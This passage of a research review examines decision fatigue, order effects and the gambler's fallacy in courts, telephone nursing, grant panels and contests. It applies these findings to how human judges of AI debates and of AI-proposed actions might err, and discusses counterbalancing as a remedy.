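The dispute over case order also affects how researchers should look for fatigue in debate. If some judges stop sooner than others, only those who kept going will judge a tenth debate, and they may be more careful or just faster. If judges can see how long a debate is before starting, they may leave the long ones for another day. Accuracy could then rise or fall over a session even if no judge got better or worse. To avoid this, a researcher would need to give every judge the same number of debates in a random order and compare each judge's early and late verdicts.

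## Later tests of decision fatigue in courts and clinics

The parole researchers suggested ego depletion as a reason for the decline they saw, and in 2011 the theory looked well supported. Roy Baumeister and colleagues had introduced it in 1998, and a 2010 analysis of the published experiments found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Larger experiments have since found almost no effect with the short tasks used in most of the research. Studies of working courts and clinics have had mixed results on whether people decide differently as they tire, and most of the reported effects are modest.

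### The record of ego depletion

In a typical experiment, half the participants do a task that demands self-control and the other half do an easier version. Researchers then compare how the two groups do on a second task. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories ran one such experiment on a total of 2,141 people. Those who had done the harder task performed worse on the second by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). With a gap that small, a random person from the harder-task group does worse than a random person from the other group about 51% of the time. With a gap of 0.62 standard deviations, that would happen 67% of the time.

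Critics objected that the tasks were unusual for the field. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked specialists to propose typical ones, and 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every letter e in a text, and half then followed a harder rule that depended on nearby vowels. The researchers measured how long all participants persisted with tracing puzzles, most of which had no solution. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, half of them avoiding the letters A and N. Everyone then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

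The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14, after Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of the participants under rules they had set in advance. With everyone included, it was 0.08, which is statistically significant but still tiny.

Avoiding two letters while writing felt about 3.1 standard deviations more effortful than writing freely, whereas the harder crossing-out rule added only about 0.5. Yet later performance differed by 0.01 after the writing task and 0.12 after the crossing-out task. If effort drains a resource, the more effortful task should have impaired later performance more, but the comparison is rough because the second tasks also differed.

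Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, deny that this test settles the matter. One possible weakness is that the first task lasted only 5 to 15 minutes. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, used a first task of 30 to 40 minutes. Participants had to look away from cues that drew their eyes, then did a second task in which they responded to some signals and held back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations and hardly varied between samples. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, also favours longer and stronger tasks.

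The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory had failed to find ego depletion, accepts the new result but calls it ordinary fatigue. The original theory held that a few minutes of self-control were enough to cause depletion. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht points out that fatigue usually takes hours to affect behaviour, and that the leading theories describe tired people as less willing, rather than less able, to make an effort. On this view, the long version of the experiment does not support the many earlier findings based on short tasks.

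### Getting tired without running out of anything

A judge late in a session may grow bored or hurried, or may decide that another careful verdict is not worth the effort. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* describes a theory of this second kind, in which fatigue signals that attention might be more useful elsewhere. If that theory is right, a bonus or a change of task could make a judge careful again without rest.

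Vigilance is a separate problem from decision fatigue. People watching for something rare tend to miss it more often the longer they watch, even when they are trying. A debate judge looking for the one misleading quotation in a long transcript has much the same task, and paying the judge more might not help.

How tired people feel is a poor guide to their motivation or performance. In the study by Vohs and colleagues, people who did the harder tasks rated their fatigue at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the others, but they were just as motivated and performed almost as well. However, an exploratory analysis suggested a larger effect among those who felt more fatigued.

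### Traffic courts in Arkansas

In Pulaski County, Arkansas, most drivers can pay a traffic ticket without seeing a court judge. Those who dispute the ticket or face some more serious charges attend an arraignment, a brief hearing where they enter a plea. If they plead not guilty and the court judge does not dismiss the charge at once, the case goes to trial.

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, collected the traffic cases that one county closed in 2019 and 2020, which contained 46,361 charges. About 16,500 charges reached a hearing, and 1,793 of those went to trial. Using a model that assumes a steady decline, they estimated that the chance of dismissal for a speeding charge at arraignment fell from about 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at the end, or roughly 3 percentage points an hour. They found no such pattern in trials.

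Hemrajani and Hobert had expected tired court judges to confirm charges, because the police officer's evidence gets the benefit of the doubt at arraignment. They had also expected fines to rise towards the legal maximum, which drivers pay if they settle without a hearing, but fines did not change significantly over a session. So the judges seem to have moved towards one easy option, dismissal, but not towards the other, the maximum fine. This supports the theory less strongly than the dismissals alone suggest.

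The order of cases was less suspect than on the parole boards. Court judges heard drivers in the order in which clerks had processed them, and the chief clerk and the lawyers on both sides said that neither the number of charges nor their seriousness affected that order. School-age drivers could jump the queue, but they made up less than 8% of the cases in the session that Hemrajani and Hobert watched. The researchers also adjusted for the type of offence, the court judge, the number of charges, the plea and whether the driver had a lawyer. Still, if clerks process people as they arrive, punctual drivers are heard first, and they may also be better prepared or more polite in ways that court records would not show.

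Hemrajani and Hobert mention two further explanations that don't involve fatigue. A court judge might have a rough quota of dismissals in mind and reach it before the session ends. Or, after several dismissals in a row, the judge might feel that a refusal was due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

### One-minute hearings and two-hour trials

The arraignments that Hemrajani and Hobert watched took about a minute each, while trials last one to two hours. Three hours on the bench could therefore include over a hundred arraignments but only two or three trials. Arraignments should show a steeper decline than trials if fatigue comes from making decisions, and a similar decline if it comes from time at work. The researchers measured hours since the session began, not the number of earlier decisions, so they could not separate the two explanations.

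A short hearing also leaves no time to recover from a lapse of attention, whereas at trial a lawyer can repeat a point the court judge has missed. The stakes are also lower at arraignment, because a driver who fails to get a charge dismissed there can still contest it at trial, where losing means punishment.

All this assumes that trials differ from arraignments, and the data on that are limited. About 21% of the 1,793 charges, which came from 1,153 cases, were dismissed. If the trials' starting times had a standard deviation of one hour, the estimated hourly change in the dismissal rate would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. A true decline of 3 points an hour, the same as at arraignment, would then fail to reach statistical significance about 30% of the time.

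### Telephone nurses in Scotland

Nurses on medical helplines listen to a caller's symptoms and decide how soon the person needs care. They can't choose their next case, which removes one of the main problems with the parole data. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019) analysed 3,948 incoming calls taken by 150 nurses on Scotland's national helpline, each over two shifts. They counted any gap of at least 15 minutes between calls as a break.

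The cautious option was to have the caller see or speak to another health professional within 12 hours. It spared the nurse from giving detailed advice and passed the final responsibility to somebody else. The odds of choosing it rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break. From just after one break to just before the next, a little over two hours later on average, the odds rose by 49%, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 75.4% to 82.0%. The total time a nurse had worked that day made no detectable difference.

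Allan and colleagues see this as a sign that short, frequent breaks would help. But the way the helpline handled busy periods could produce the same pattern. When demand was high, staff put less urgent callers in a queue and nurses rang them back later. Allan and colleagues excluded these return calls because the nurse already knew they were not urgent. Nurses also go longest without a 15-minute gap during busy periods. The incoming calls late in a long stretch may therefore have been more urgent on average.

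A small number of queued callers could explain the result. Suppose that 75 of every 100 callers need same-day care, and that during a busy period a third of the other 25 go into the queue. Of the roughly 92 callers who remain, 82% need same-day care. Only 8% of callers have moved to the queue in this example, whereas return calls made up 24% of all calls in the data. Allan and colleagues adjusted for the hour of the day, which would account for regular rush hours but not for an unexpectedly busy afternoon. They had no record of what callers said, so they could not check whether the later referrals were less appropriate.

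### Telephone nurses in Sweden

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied a similar service and found no sign of fatigue in nurses' decisions. The paper is a registered report, so the journal accepted the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data. They had developed the plan on 203,100 earlier judgements from the same service. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

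The main tests used a small part of those data, chosen to make the comparisons fair. One compared nurses during the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for about 40 minutes and had taken 4. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients, and nobody chose which nurse got which caller. The other test compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only breaks with at least five closely spaced calls on each side, so nurses were busy both before and after. This guards against the problem with queued callers in the Scottish data.

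Andersson and colleagues predicted that a tired nurse would collect less information and so fall back more often on the rating that nurse usually gives for that kind of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, on a scale from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately), because a higher rating is the safe choice when they are unsure.

Neither prediction held. Nurses near the end of a shift rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent than nurses who had just started, with a 95% interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.10, but ratings were 0.04 standard deviations lower before a break than after one. The odds of giving the usual rating were 7% higher late in a shift and 9% lower before a break, and both intervals were consistent with no change.

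| | Scotland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the main analyses of urgency | 3,948 | 9,648 (shifts) and 3,794 (breaks) |
| Average length of a call | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| What counted as a break | Any gap of 15 minutes or more | A gap of 8 to 40 minutes between busy periods |
| Effect of total time at work | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of time since a break | Cautious decisions rose from 75% to 82% | None detected |

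The two studies' results match on total time at work and differ only on breaks. Both studies used about the same number of calls to test breaks, so the Swedish total of 231,076 calls is no reason to prefer its result. The Swedish design is a better reason, because the analysis was fixed in advance and compared calls from equally busy periods.

The disagreement might also reflect how long the nurses had worked without a break. The Scottish nurses worked for more than two hours on average between breaks. Five Swedish calls of average length, with gaps of up to five minutes, take about 40 minutes to an hour. Some Swedish nurses had worked longer than that before their break, but the comparison did not require them to. If fatigue takes hours to build up, as Inzlicht argues, some of the Swedish nurses may not have been tired yet.

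### How strong is the Swedish result?

Andersson and colleagues report their evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. But a Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed under the second hypothesis, and they assumed that enormous effects were plausible. For the urgency ratings, they gave the possible change a standard deviation of 10 points. In the comparison of shifts, that puts more than two-thirds of the probability on changes larger than the whole scale from 0 to 4. With this assumption, the Bayes factor can favor no effect even when a small effect exists.

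The figure of 22 comes from the urgency ratings in the overlapping shifts. Suppose that, under the fatigue hypothesis, most effects would be smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect. The same estimate and standard error then give a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of fatigue, which is very weak evidence.

The intervals are a better guide, and in both comparisons they make an effect on urgency of much more than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. The Scottish result converts to about 0.22 standard deviations, so the Swedish study would probably have detected an effect that large, though it could have missed a small one.

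Andersson and colleagues also show how easily a researcher could have inferred fatigue from the same data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. The rise could be due to differences in the callers rather than fatigue, since people who ring a nurse at midnight may be more seriously ill, and their local clinic is closed.

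### Why a count of significant results settles little

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Fatigue had a statistically significant effect in 45% of the tests. Two of the reviewers, Julia Allan and Daniel Powell, had also worked on the Scottish study.

If fatigue never had any effect and the studies were sound, only about 5% of tests should be significant. Fatigue might therefore affect decisions only in some settings, or its effect might be too small for many studies to detect. But anything else that changes over the day can also produce a significant result, as the Swedish calls show, and journals may be more likely to publish positive findings. Counting significant tests can't distinguish these explanations or measure how large the effects are.

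Maier and colleagues also found that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently, which makes it easy to fit the theory to any result. Andersson and colleagues list patterns that could fit decision fatigue, including doctors prescribing more opioids later in the day and doctors prescribing fewer painkillers on night shifts. Research on courts is also mixed. Andersson and colleagues cite one further study as evidence for fatigue and two as evidence against it, including Shroff and Vamvourellis's 2022 study of pretrial release decisions.

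### Does judging a debate resemble any of this?

The Arkansas results make fatigue most plausible when people make many quick, low-stakes decisions with an easy default. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies heavily on the contrast between arraignments and trials in one county. The Swedish nurses also made quick, repetitive decisions with a safe option available, but showed no clear effect. However, the stakes were higher for their decisions, and software prompted them with questions to ask.

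Judging a long debate is more like judging a trial, because the judge has to weigh conflicting evidence and usually has no default answer. Shorter debates are closer to the nurses' calls. Rahman and colleagues' participants judged only five or six of them an hour, while a judge at arraignment can make about forty rulings in that time. On this evidence, judges seem unlikely to drift strongly towards one kind of verdict over a session of such debates.

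A loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because none of these field studies measured accuracy. They tracked how often people chose a particular option. If a court judge wrongly dismissed more charges late in the day and wrongly confirmed equally many extra charges, the dismissal rate would stay the same. Researchers could measure such errors directly with debates on questions that have known answers.

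The theory behind the Swedish predictions also suggests how fatigue could strengthen a position bias. It treats attention as a cost that people weigh against the benefit of deciding well. For a choice between two debaters, it implies:

log odds of choosing the right side = log odds of usually choosing that position + (benefit of being right ÷ cost of attention)

Suppose a judge chooses the first debater 60% of the time overall, and the last term is 2 when the judge is fresh. The judge is then right 92% of the time when the first debater is right and 83% of the time when the second is. If fatigue doubles the effort that attention takes, the last term falls to 1. With the same overall lean, the judge's accuracy falls to 80% and 64%, and the gap between the positions grows from 9 percentage points to 16. The study of Swedish nurses comes closest to testing this. Late in a shift, the nurses relied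 on their usual ratings at most about 5 percentage points more often.

A long debate could also tire the judge before it ends. The recency effect in the belief-adjustment example depended on the judge being equally sensitive to both arguments. If the judge's sensitivity is instead *s* for the first argument and *t* for the second, the second speaker keeps the advantage only when:

*t* > *s* ÷ (1 + *s*)

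If the judge's sensitivity to the first argument is 0.5, the second speaker's advantage disappears once sensitivity to the second argument falls to 0.33. At 0.3, the judge ends with a belief of 0.525 in the first speaker's answer, a slight primacy effect. Fatigue within a case could therefore reverse the order effect that a short debate would show. Researchers could test this by having people judge short and long versions of the same debate, each in both reading orders.

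## Grant panels and contests: scoring many candidates one after another

Grant panels and contest juries also judge candidates one after another, and many take them in an order close to random. This makes order effects easier to identify than on the parole boards, where prisoners with lawyers tended to come first. Most of the effects researchers have found depend on whether a candidate came first or on how the previous candidate fared, and few look like a gradual decline from fatigue.

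### Projects that follow a funded project

*The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2021) studied how a large multinational professional services firm chose research projects. Staff applied for modest sums, such as £48,000 for software to predict how glass behaves in an explosion. Four times a year, a panel of five senior managers went through the applications in a printed booklet, normally deciding on each before turning to the next. The longest agendas had about 90 applications.

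Between 2006 and 2008, the panel made 604 final decisions over 16 days of meetings. The researchers left out the first decision of each day, since no other decision came before it that day, and analysed the remaining 588. The panel refused 29% of these projects, fully funded 38% and partly funded the rest.

A project did worse if the panel had just funded another one. Among projects that received money, the predicted share of the requested sum was 23% lower after a funded project than after a refusal or postponement. The estimated chance of receiving any money was also lower, at about 68% instead of 77%, but this effect is less certain because its 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Criscuolo and colleagues also repeated this analysis on 10,000 shuffled versions of the project order. The result from the real order was among the most extreme 5%.

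The order was not completely random, because the panel's secretary first grouped applications by field, such as acoustics or bridges, then ordered each group by surname, by application number or at random. Neighbouring projects were therefore often from the same field. The projects that came right after funded ones also tended to be slightly stronger, judging by features such as the length of the proposal and support from colleagues. This should have raised their scores, so it can't explain why they did worse.

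It is harder to rule out that the panel wanted to spread money across fields. After funding one bridge project, it might have been less willing to fund another. The researchers partly accounted for this by adjusting for the number of proposals from the same field and for how closely a project's wording resembled that of projects already funded that day.

A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, because in most years the firm struggled to spend its research budget. The effect also remained when the researchers adjusted for the money left before each decision. If the panel had been protecting a budget, every earlier award should have affected the decision, but a project reviewed three places earlier had no detectable influence.

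### Did the panel tire?

Criscuolo and colleagues expected a tired panel to rely more on its previous decision. Around the 57th project in a meeting, the reduction after a funded project was 55% instead of 23%. They attribute this to fatigue, but they recorded only each project's position, not how tired anyone was. Only the busiest meetings went on that long, so something else about them, such as the larger number of rival applications, could have contributed.

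Their statistical model also shows which projects the change affected. It predicts an underlying score that matches the share of the request awarded, except that it can fall below 0 for a refusal or rise above 1 for full funding. With everything else held constant, the part of the score that depends on position and the previous decision is:

after an unfunded project: 0.295 × ln(position)

after a funded project: 0.750 − 0.035 × ln(position)

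| Position in the meeting | After an unfunded project | After a funded project | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.32 | 0.71 | +0.39 |
| 10th | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| 23rd | 0.92 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| 57th | 1.19 | 0.61 | −0.58 |

The gap grew because projects that followed an unfunded one did better as the meeting went on, while projects that followed a funded one scored about the same throughout. Both columns would fall if the panel had refused more projects as it tired, as people often say parole boards do. Averaged over the two groups, position made no significant difference. The positive gap near the start is less reliable because it comes from fitting a single curve to all positions.

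The effect occurred even with five people on the panel. One member introduced each project and led the discussion, and the effect was larger when that member had a heavy workload or knew more about the field than the others. An introducer influenced by the previous decision may have influenced the rest of the panel.

### The first proposal and the first answer

Bian, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Good to Go First?*, found a penalty for the first candidate in a series. Experts at an innovation fund competition in Beijing read written proposals from young companies competing for substantial prize money. The experts were assigned almost at random and had no contact that could have influenced their scores.

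The proposal an evaluator read first was at a disadvantage to those in every later position. A company whose proposal was read first needed total assets in the top tenth just to match a company in the bottom tenth whose proposal was read later. The result was similar when the researchers controlled for stable differences between companies and between evaluators.

The penalty for going first may be much smaller than the comparison with assets suggests, because that comparison depends on how much the evaluators cared about assets. If moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth in assets added only two points out of 100, the penalty would also be about two points.

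The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, found an advantage in going first. Applied, a recruitment company that the team had set up, wanted to check the design of its software. About 150 people recruited online rated written answers from 80 real job applicants to four questions, giving each answer one to five stars. Each person rated 100 answers, an average of about 25 per question, one question at a time and in a random order that differed from person to person.

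The first answer received 3.52 stars on average, compared with 3.35 for all answers. That 0.17-star difference was as large as the gap between the candidates ranked 1st and 12th, or between the 12th, who was on the borderline for an interview, and the 29th, who would not get one. The advantage returned at the start of each new question, when people had already rated many answers, so their inexperience with the task can't fully explain it.

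Ratings also moved closer to the consensus. On the first question, the average distance between a person's rating of an answer and that answer's mean rating was about 17% smaller for the last answer than for the first. Fatigue and carelessness should have made ratings more erratic, so this looks like learning.

Agreement can also grow because raters get bored and stop reading. Suppose the answers' true averages centre on three stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a careful rater's scores scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.9. Someone who gives every answer three stars without reading it will typically be closer to the true averages than the careful rater. However, the largest deviations came at the beginning, when people were still getting used to the answers and had little time to grow bored. Learning is therefore the more plausible explanation, though a test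 with known correct answers would be more convincing.

### How large are these effects beside ordinary disagreement?

Reviewers often disagree about the same application, and the size of order effects can be compared with that disagreement. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) brought together 42 experienced reviewers in four panels to assess 25 real applications for cancer research funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Before the meeting, three reviewers in a panel scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

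The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.084 before discussion; researchers usually want at least 0.8. Discussion brought the assigned reviewers within each panel closer together, raising the average alpha from 0.09 to 0.55.

But the panels moved further apart. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. One application received a final score of 20 from one panel and 50 from another, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90. A third panel gave it 29, and the fourth ranked it too low to discuss.

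One exchange shows how a panel can settle on its own standard. Three reviewers had each given an application a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very high score for work with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5, a worse rating. Like real panels, these panels discussed the strongest applications first, so their scores can't show whether the order itself had any effect.

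The 1.3-point gap between panels is about 16% of its scale's range, and the 0.17-star advantage for the first job answer is about 4% of its scale's range. On this rough comparison, the choice of panel mattered about four times as much as being first. However, the 1.3-point gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of up to four scores, so two panels picked at random would differ by less.

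*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), from the same research project, concluded that the result depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. This finding may make reviewers look less reliable than they are. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that measures of agreement can fall to zero simply because the applications are all of similar quality. That may apply here, since 16 of the 25 cancer applications had won funding at their first attempt.

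*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on far more reviews than those of the 25 applications. It analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical review was 0.57 points from its application's average. Converted to this scale, the first-answer advantage would be about 0.26 points, a little under half that distance.

An effect of that size could still matter, because much of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the applications. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that differences between applications account for between 18% and 29% of the variance in individual scores. Suppose the figure is 20%. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.08, so the applications themselves differ with a standard deviation of:

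√0.20 × 1.08 = 0.48

An advantage of 0.26 points is then about half a standard deviation of the differences the reviewers are trying to detect. This comparison is loose because it applies a result about job answers to research grants. But it shows how an order effect can be smaller than the disagreement between reviewers and still move a candidate past many others. As with juries, adding reviewers would not remove the effect if they all read the applications in the same order.

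### Later performers in contests

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that later performers tended to score higher in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (2017) describes how Glejser and Heyndels found the same pattern in the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a Belgian classical music contest, and Haan and others found it in Eurovision. In both contests, a random draw set the order.

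In *Important Eurovision research*, Dean repeats a newspaper's summary of Bruine de Bruin's work, which gave the last act a 13% chance of winning and the first act 6%. Over the 47 contests from 1957 to 2003, those percentages amount to about six wins and three wins, a difference that chance could easily produce. The scores of all the performers are better evidence of an order effect than the number of wins from two positions.

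Late performers could have an advantage in song contests where jurors give marks only after everyone has performed, because the last songs are freshest in their minds. Figure skating judges give marks after each performance, so forgetting the early skaters can't fully explain the advantage of skating late.

The first-round draw can also affect later rounds. In figure skating, the order of the first round is random, but the better skaters from that round perform later in the second. Skaters who drew a late place in the first round scored higher in both rounds. Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) point out that classical music competitions often keep the same order from round to round, with the same jury, so a pianist who draws the first slot may have to open every stage.

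Performers may do better or worse depending on when they appear. A late skater may know what score to beat, and a late singer may have a livelier audience. Written proposals are the same whenever they are read, so for a judge who reads debate transcripts, the Beijing fund and the job answers are closer comparisons than the contests.

Late candidates do not always do better. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, studied the round of *The Great British Bake Off* in which the judges taste dishes without knowing who made them. The judges favoured the first dish, and the pattern also appeared in other English-language versions of the programme. Appetite may be part of the reason, since the first mouthful of cake is probably more enjoyable than the tenth. Reading arguments has no obvious equivalent to this loss of appetite.

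### An unsettled scale and comparison with the last candidate

A juror at the start of a contest does not know how good the later candidates are. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, propose that people avoid very high and very low scores until they know how to use the scale. A juror who gives the first pianist full marks cannot score a better one higher. Going early therefore hurts excellent candidates and helps poor ones. Gymnastics coaches seem to know this, because they put their best performer last.

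A pull towards the middle of the scale in early ratings explains why late performers have an advantage in contests where most finalists are good. It fits the job answers less well. Their average rating was 3.35, above the middle of the scale, so this pull would have lowered the first rating, but the first rating was higher than average, at 3.52. The raters may have been generous with the first answer because they had not yet seen how good an answer could be.

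Judges who have not yet settled on a scoring scale could favor or penalize the first candidate, depending on what they expected. Evaluators who expected better proposals may score the first ones harshly and relax later, while those who expected little may start generously. This explanation is plausible but hard to test after the fact, because almost any result for the first candidate could fit some earlier expectation. Researchers would have to ask judges before the first case what standard they expect.

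The previous candidate can also affect how judges see the next one. In the Behavioural Insights Team's test, an average answer scored lower after one from a top-ten candidate and higher after one from a bottom-ten candidate. Weak answers had the stronger effect and also helped candidates two and three places later.

The research panel did not show the same kind of contrast. Criscuolo and colleagues estimated each project's quality from features that predicted funding. After they accounted for whether the panel had funded the previous project, projects that followed a higher-quality one tended to receive more money. They should have received less if the panel had been comparing each project with the last. The quality measure is crude, but the result suggests that the panel was reacting to its previous decision rather than to the previous project.

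### Expecting decisions to alternate

Court judges may also fall for the gambler's fallacy, which Hemrajani and Hobert mentioned in connection with traffic courts. After accepting several applicants in a row, they may expect the next case to be weak and read it with that expectation.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this pattern among US asylum judges, loan officers reviewing applications and baseball umpires calling pitches. In all three settings, people decided the opposite way from their previous case more often than the merits of the cases could explain.

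The effects on individual decisions were fairly small. Chen and colleagues found that court judges were between 0.5 and 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting the previous case than after denying it, depending on the analysis. After two grants in a row, the reduction reached 5.5 points. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46* reports that the equivalent figure for umpires was 1.5 points and that the data included 150,357 asylum decisions.

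Small effects can have serious consequences when there are many decisions. In an early draft, Chen and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of asylum decisions would have gone the other way without this tendency. At 2%, that would be about 3,000 people across all the cases in the data.

The tendency was stronger among less experienced people and after longer streaks. It was also stronger when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate. Chen and colleagues consider the gambler's fallacy a better explanation than quotas, learning or a wish to treat everyone fairly, but they could not completely rule out that people judged each case by contrast with the previous one.

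The research panel's decisions also fit this explanation. A project did worse after two funded projects than after one, though the evidence for this difference was weak (one-sided p = 0.07). Criscuolo and colleagues describe contrast and the gambler's fallacy as nearly impossible to separate with data on decisions alone, because both can lower a candidate's chances after a good one. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to ask people what they expect before they see the next case.

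We can't assume that every judge tends to alternate, because in other series of decisions judges tend to repeat their previous decision. Daljord and colleagues saw signs of this on the Israeli parole boards, and Criscuolo and colleagues cite Bindler and Hjalmarsson's finding that juries in nineteenth-century England tended to repeat their previous verdict.

### What could carry over to a run of debates

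A debate judge compares two sides and does not have to place either on a scale that runs through the whole session. Suppose the judge has become stricter since the morning, or has just read an unusually good debate, and now gives every argument a lower mark. For a debate between A and B:

A's lead = (merit of A − reduction) − (merit of B − reduction) = merit of A − merit of B

The reduction applies equally to both sides, so it cancels out. An unsettled scale and contrast with the previous debate should therefore affect who wins much less than they affect grant scores. They could still change how confident the judge feels, or how many rounds the judge wants to read before deciding.

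The cancellation can fail if the judge scores each side separately. In the test with job answers, the first answer had an advantage every time the question changed, and each debate also begins with a new question. A judge who scores the first argument before reading the second may not have settled on a standard yet, and may then apply a firmer one to the other side. If the 0.17-star advantage applied here, the first speaker would start every debate slightly ahead. Having the judge read both arguments and then say only which side won should reduce this problem, though the judge may still score each one privately.

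Contrast could also affect how arguments are judged within a debate. An ordinary argument may look strong because it follows a poor one. When the two differ that much, the contrast usually exaggerates the better side's existing lead. Contrast would matter more in longer debates, where a speaker's strong second round might make their adequate third round look weak.

Contrast effects could carry over from one debate to the next if the judge can recognise the advisors. If the same named system appears in every debate, its last performance may affect how the judge sees its next one, while its opponent has no such history. The effect would then apply to only one side, so it would not cancel out.

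The expectation of alternation is the most likely of these mechanisms to affect a debate verdict directly. It applies to the decision itself, so comparing two sides does not remove it. A judge who has chosen the first speaker four times in a row may suspect that the second speaker is due. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, where every claim was either true or false, a judge might also have expected a true claim after several verdicts of "false".

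Debate judges may resemble the people in whom Chen and colleagues found the strongest effects, since an overseer might give inexperienced people a batch of similar questions to judge in quick succession, with little reward for accuracy. But if the effect is no larger than in the asylum cases, it would change few verdicts.

If a judge leaned away from the side they had just chosen, the lean would favor the correct answer about as often as the wrong one. Average accuracy could therefore hide the effect, as with speaking order, and a researcher would have to compare each verdict with the one before it to detect it.

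The errors would mostly go in one direction if one kind of answer were usually correct. Suppose a judge decides whether to allow each action an AI system proposes, and 90% of the actions are safe. Long runs of "allow" would be normal, but a judge who expects alternation would become suspicious after each run. This suspicion would mostly lead the judge to block safe actions. In a session where most actions were dangerous, the same tendency would lead the judge to allow some of them.

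Judges may also carry over what they learn from one debate to the next, which would counteract the effects of fatigue. In their first few debates, they might learn how an advisor hides a weak point or which quotations are worth checking. Khan and colleagues' judges may have done much of this learning in training, before the main test. Liu and colleagues' participants judged only one real debate, perhaps before they had settled on a method.

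If judges learn and tire in the same session, their accuracy might stay level because the effects cancel out, for example if practice adds five points and fatigue removes five. Bringing the same judges back the next day could separate the two, because they should keep most of what they learned and recover from most of their tiredness overnight. If they begin the second day more accurate than they ended the first, fatigue had probably lowered their accuracy. The comparison needs different debates of equal difficulty on the two days, since judges may remember the answers to questions they have already seen.

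## Counterbalancing and blind ordering

Legal training did not protect people from order effects, and no instruction removed them from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The alternative is to accept these effects and arrange the order so that they do less harm. Counterbalancing puts each side in each position equally often, so a preference for one position helps both sides by the same amount. Blind ordering also keeps the debaters from knowing the order and the judge from knowing which advisor is which.

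### Four ways to balance the order

Researchers use "counterbalancing" and "swapping" to refer to several procedures that differ in how much reading they require and in what a changed verdict means.

| Procedure | Cost per debate | Risk of carry-over between readings | What a changed verdict could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the order at random, one judge | One reading | None | There is no second verdict to compare |
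| Show both orders to different judges | Two readings | None | Order, or a difference between the judges |
| Show both orders to the same judge | Two readings | High for people, none for a model in a fresh session | Order, memory of the first reading, or an unstable judge |
| Rerun a sequential debate with the speakers reversed | A new debate and a second reading | High if the same person judges both | Reading order, the last word, or new arguments |

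Tossing a coin to decide which side goes first in each debate stops one kind of answer from always getting the better position, without giving the judge more to read. Any single verdict may still depend on the order. The coin can also produce an uneven split over a short run. In 20 debates, there is about a 12% chance that one side will go first at least 14 times. Shuffling a list with ten debates in each order guarantees an even split.

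When different judges read the two orders, each judge reads the debate only once, so an earlier reading can't affect a later one. But people also disagree for reasons unrelated to order. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors and no position bias, will disagree on 32% of debates. One disagreement is therefore weak evidence of an order effect, though the average over many debates can be strong evidence. Liu and colleagues could have separated the effect of speaking order from that of the story, without recruiting more readers, by reversing the speakers for half the readers of each detective story.

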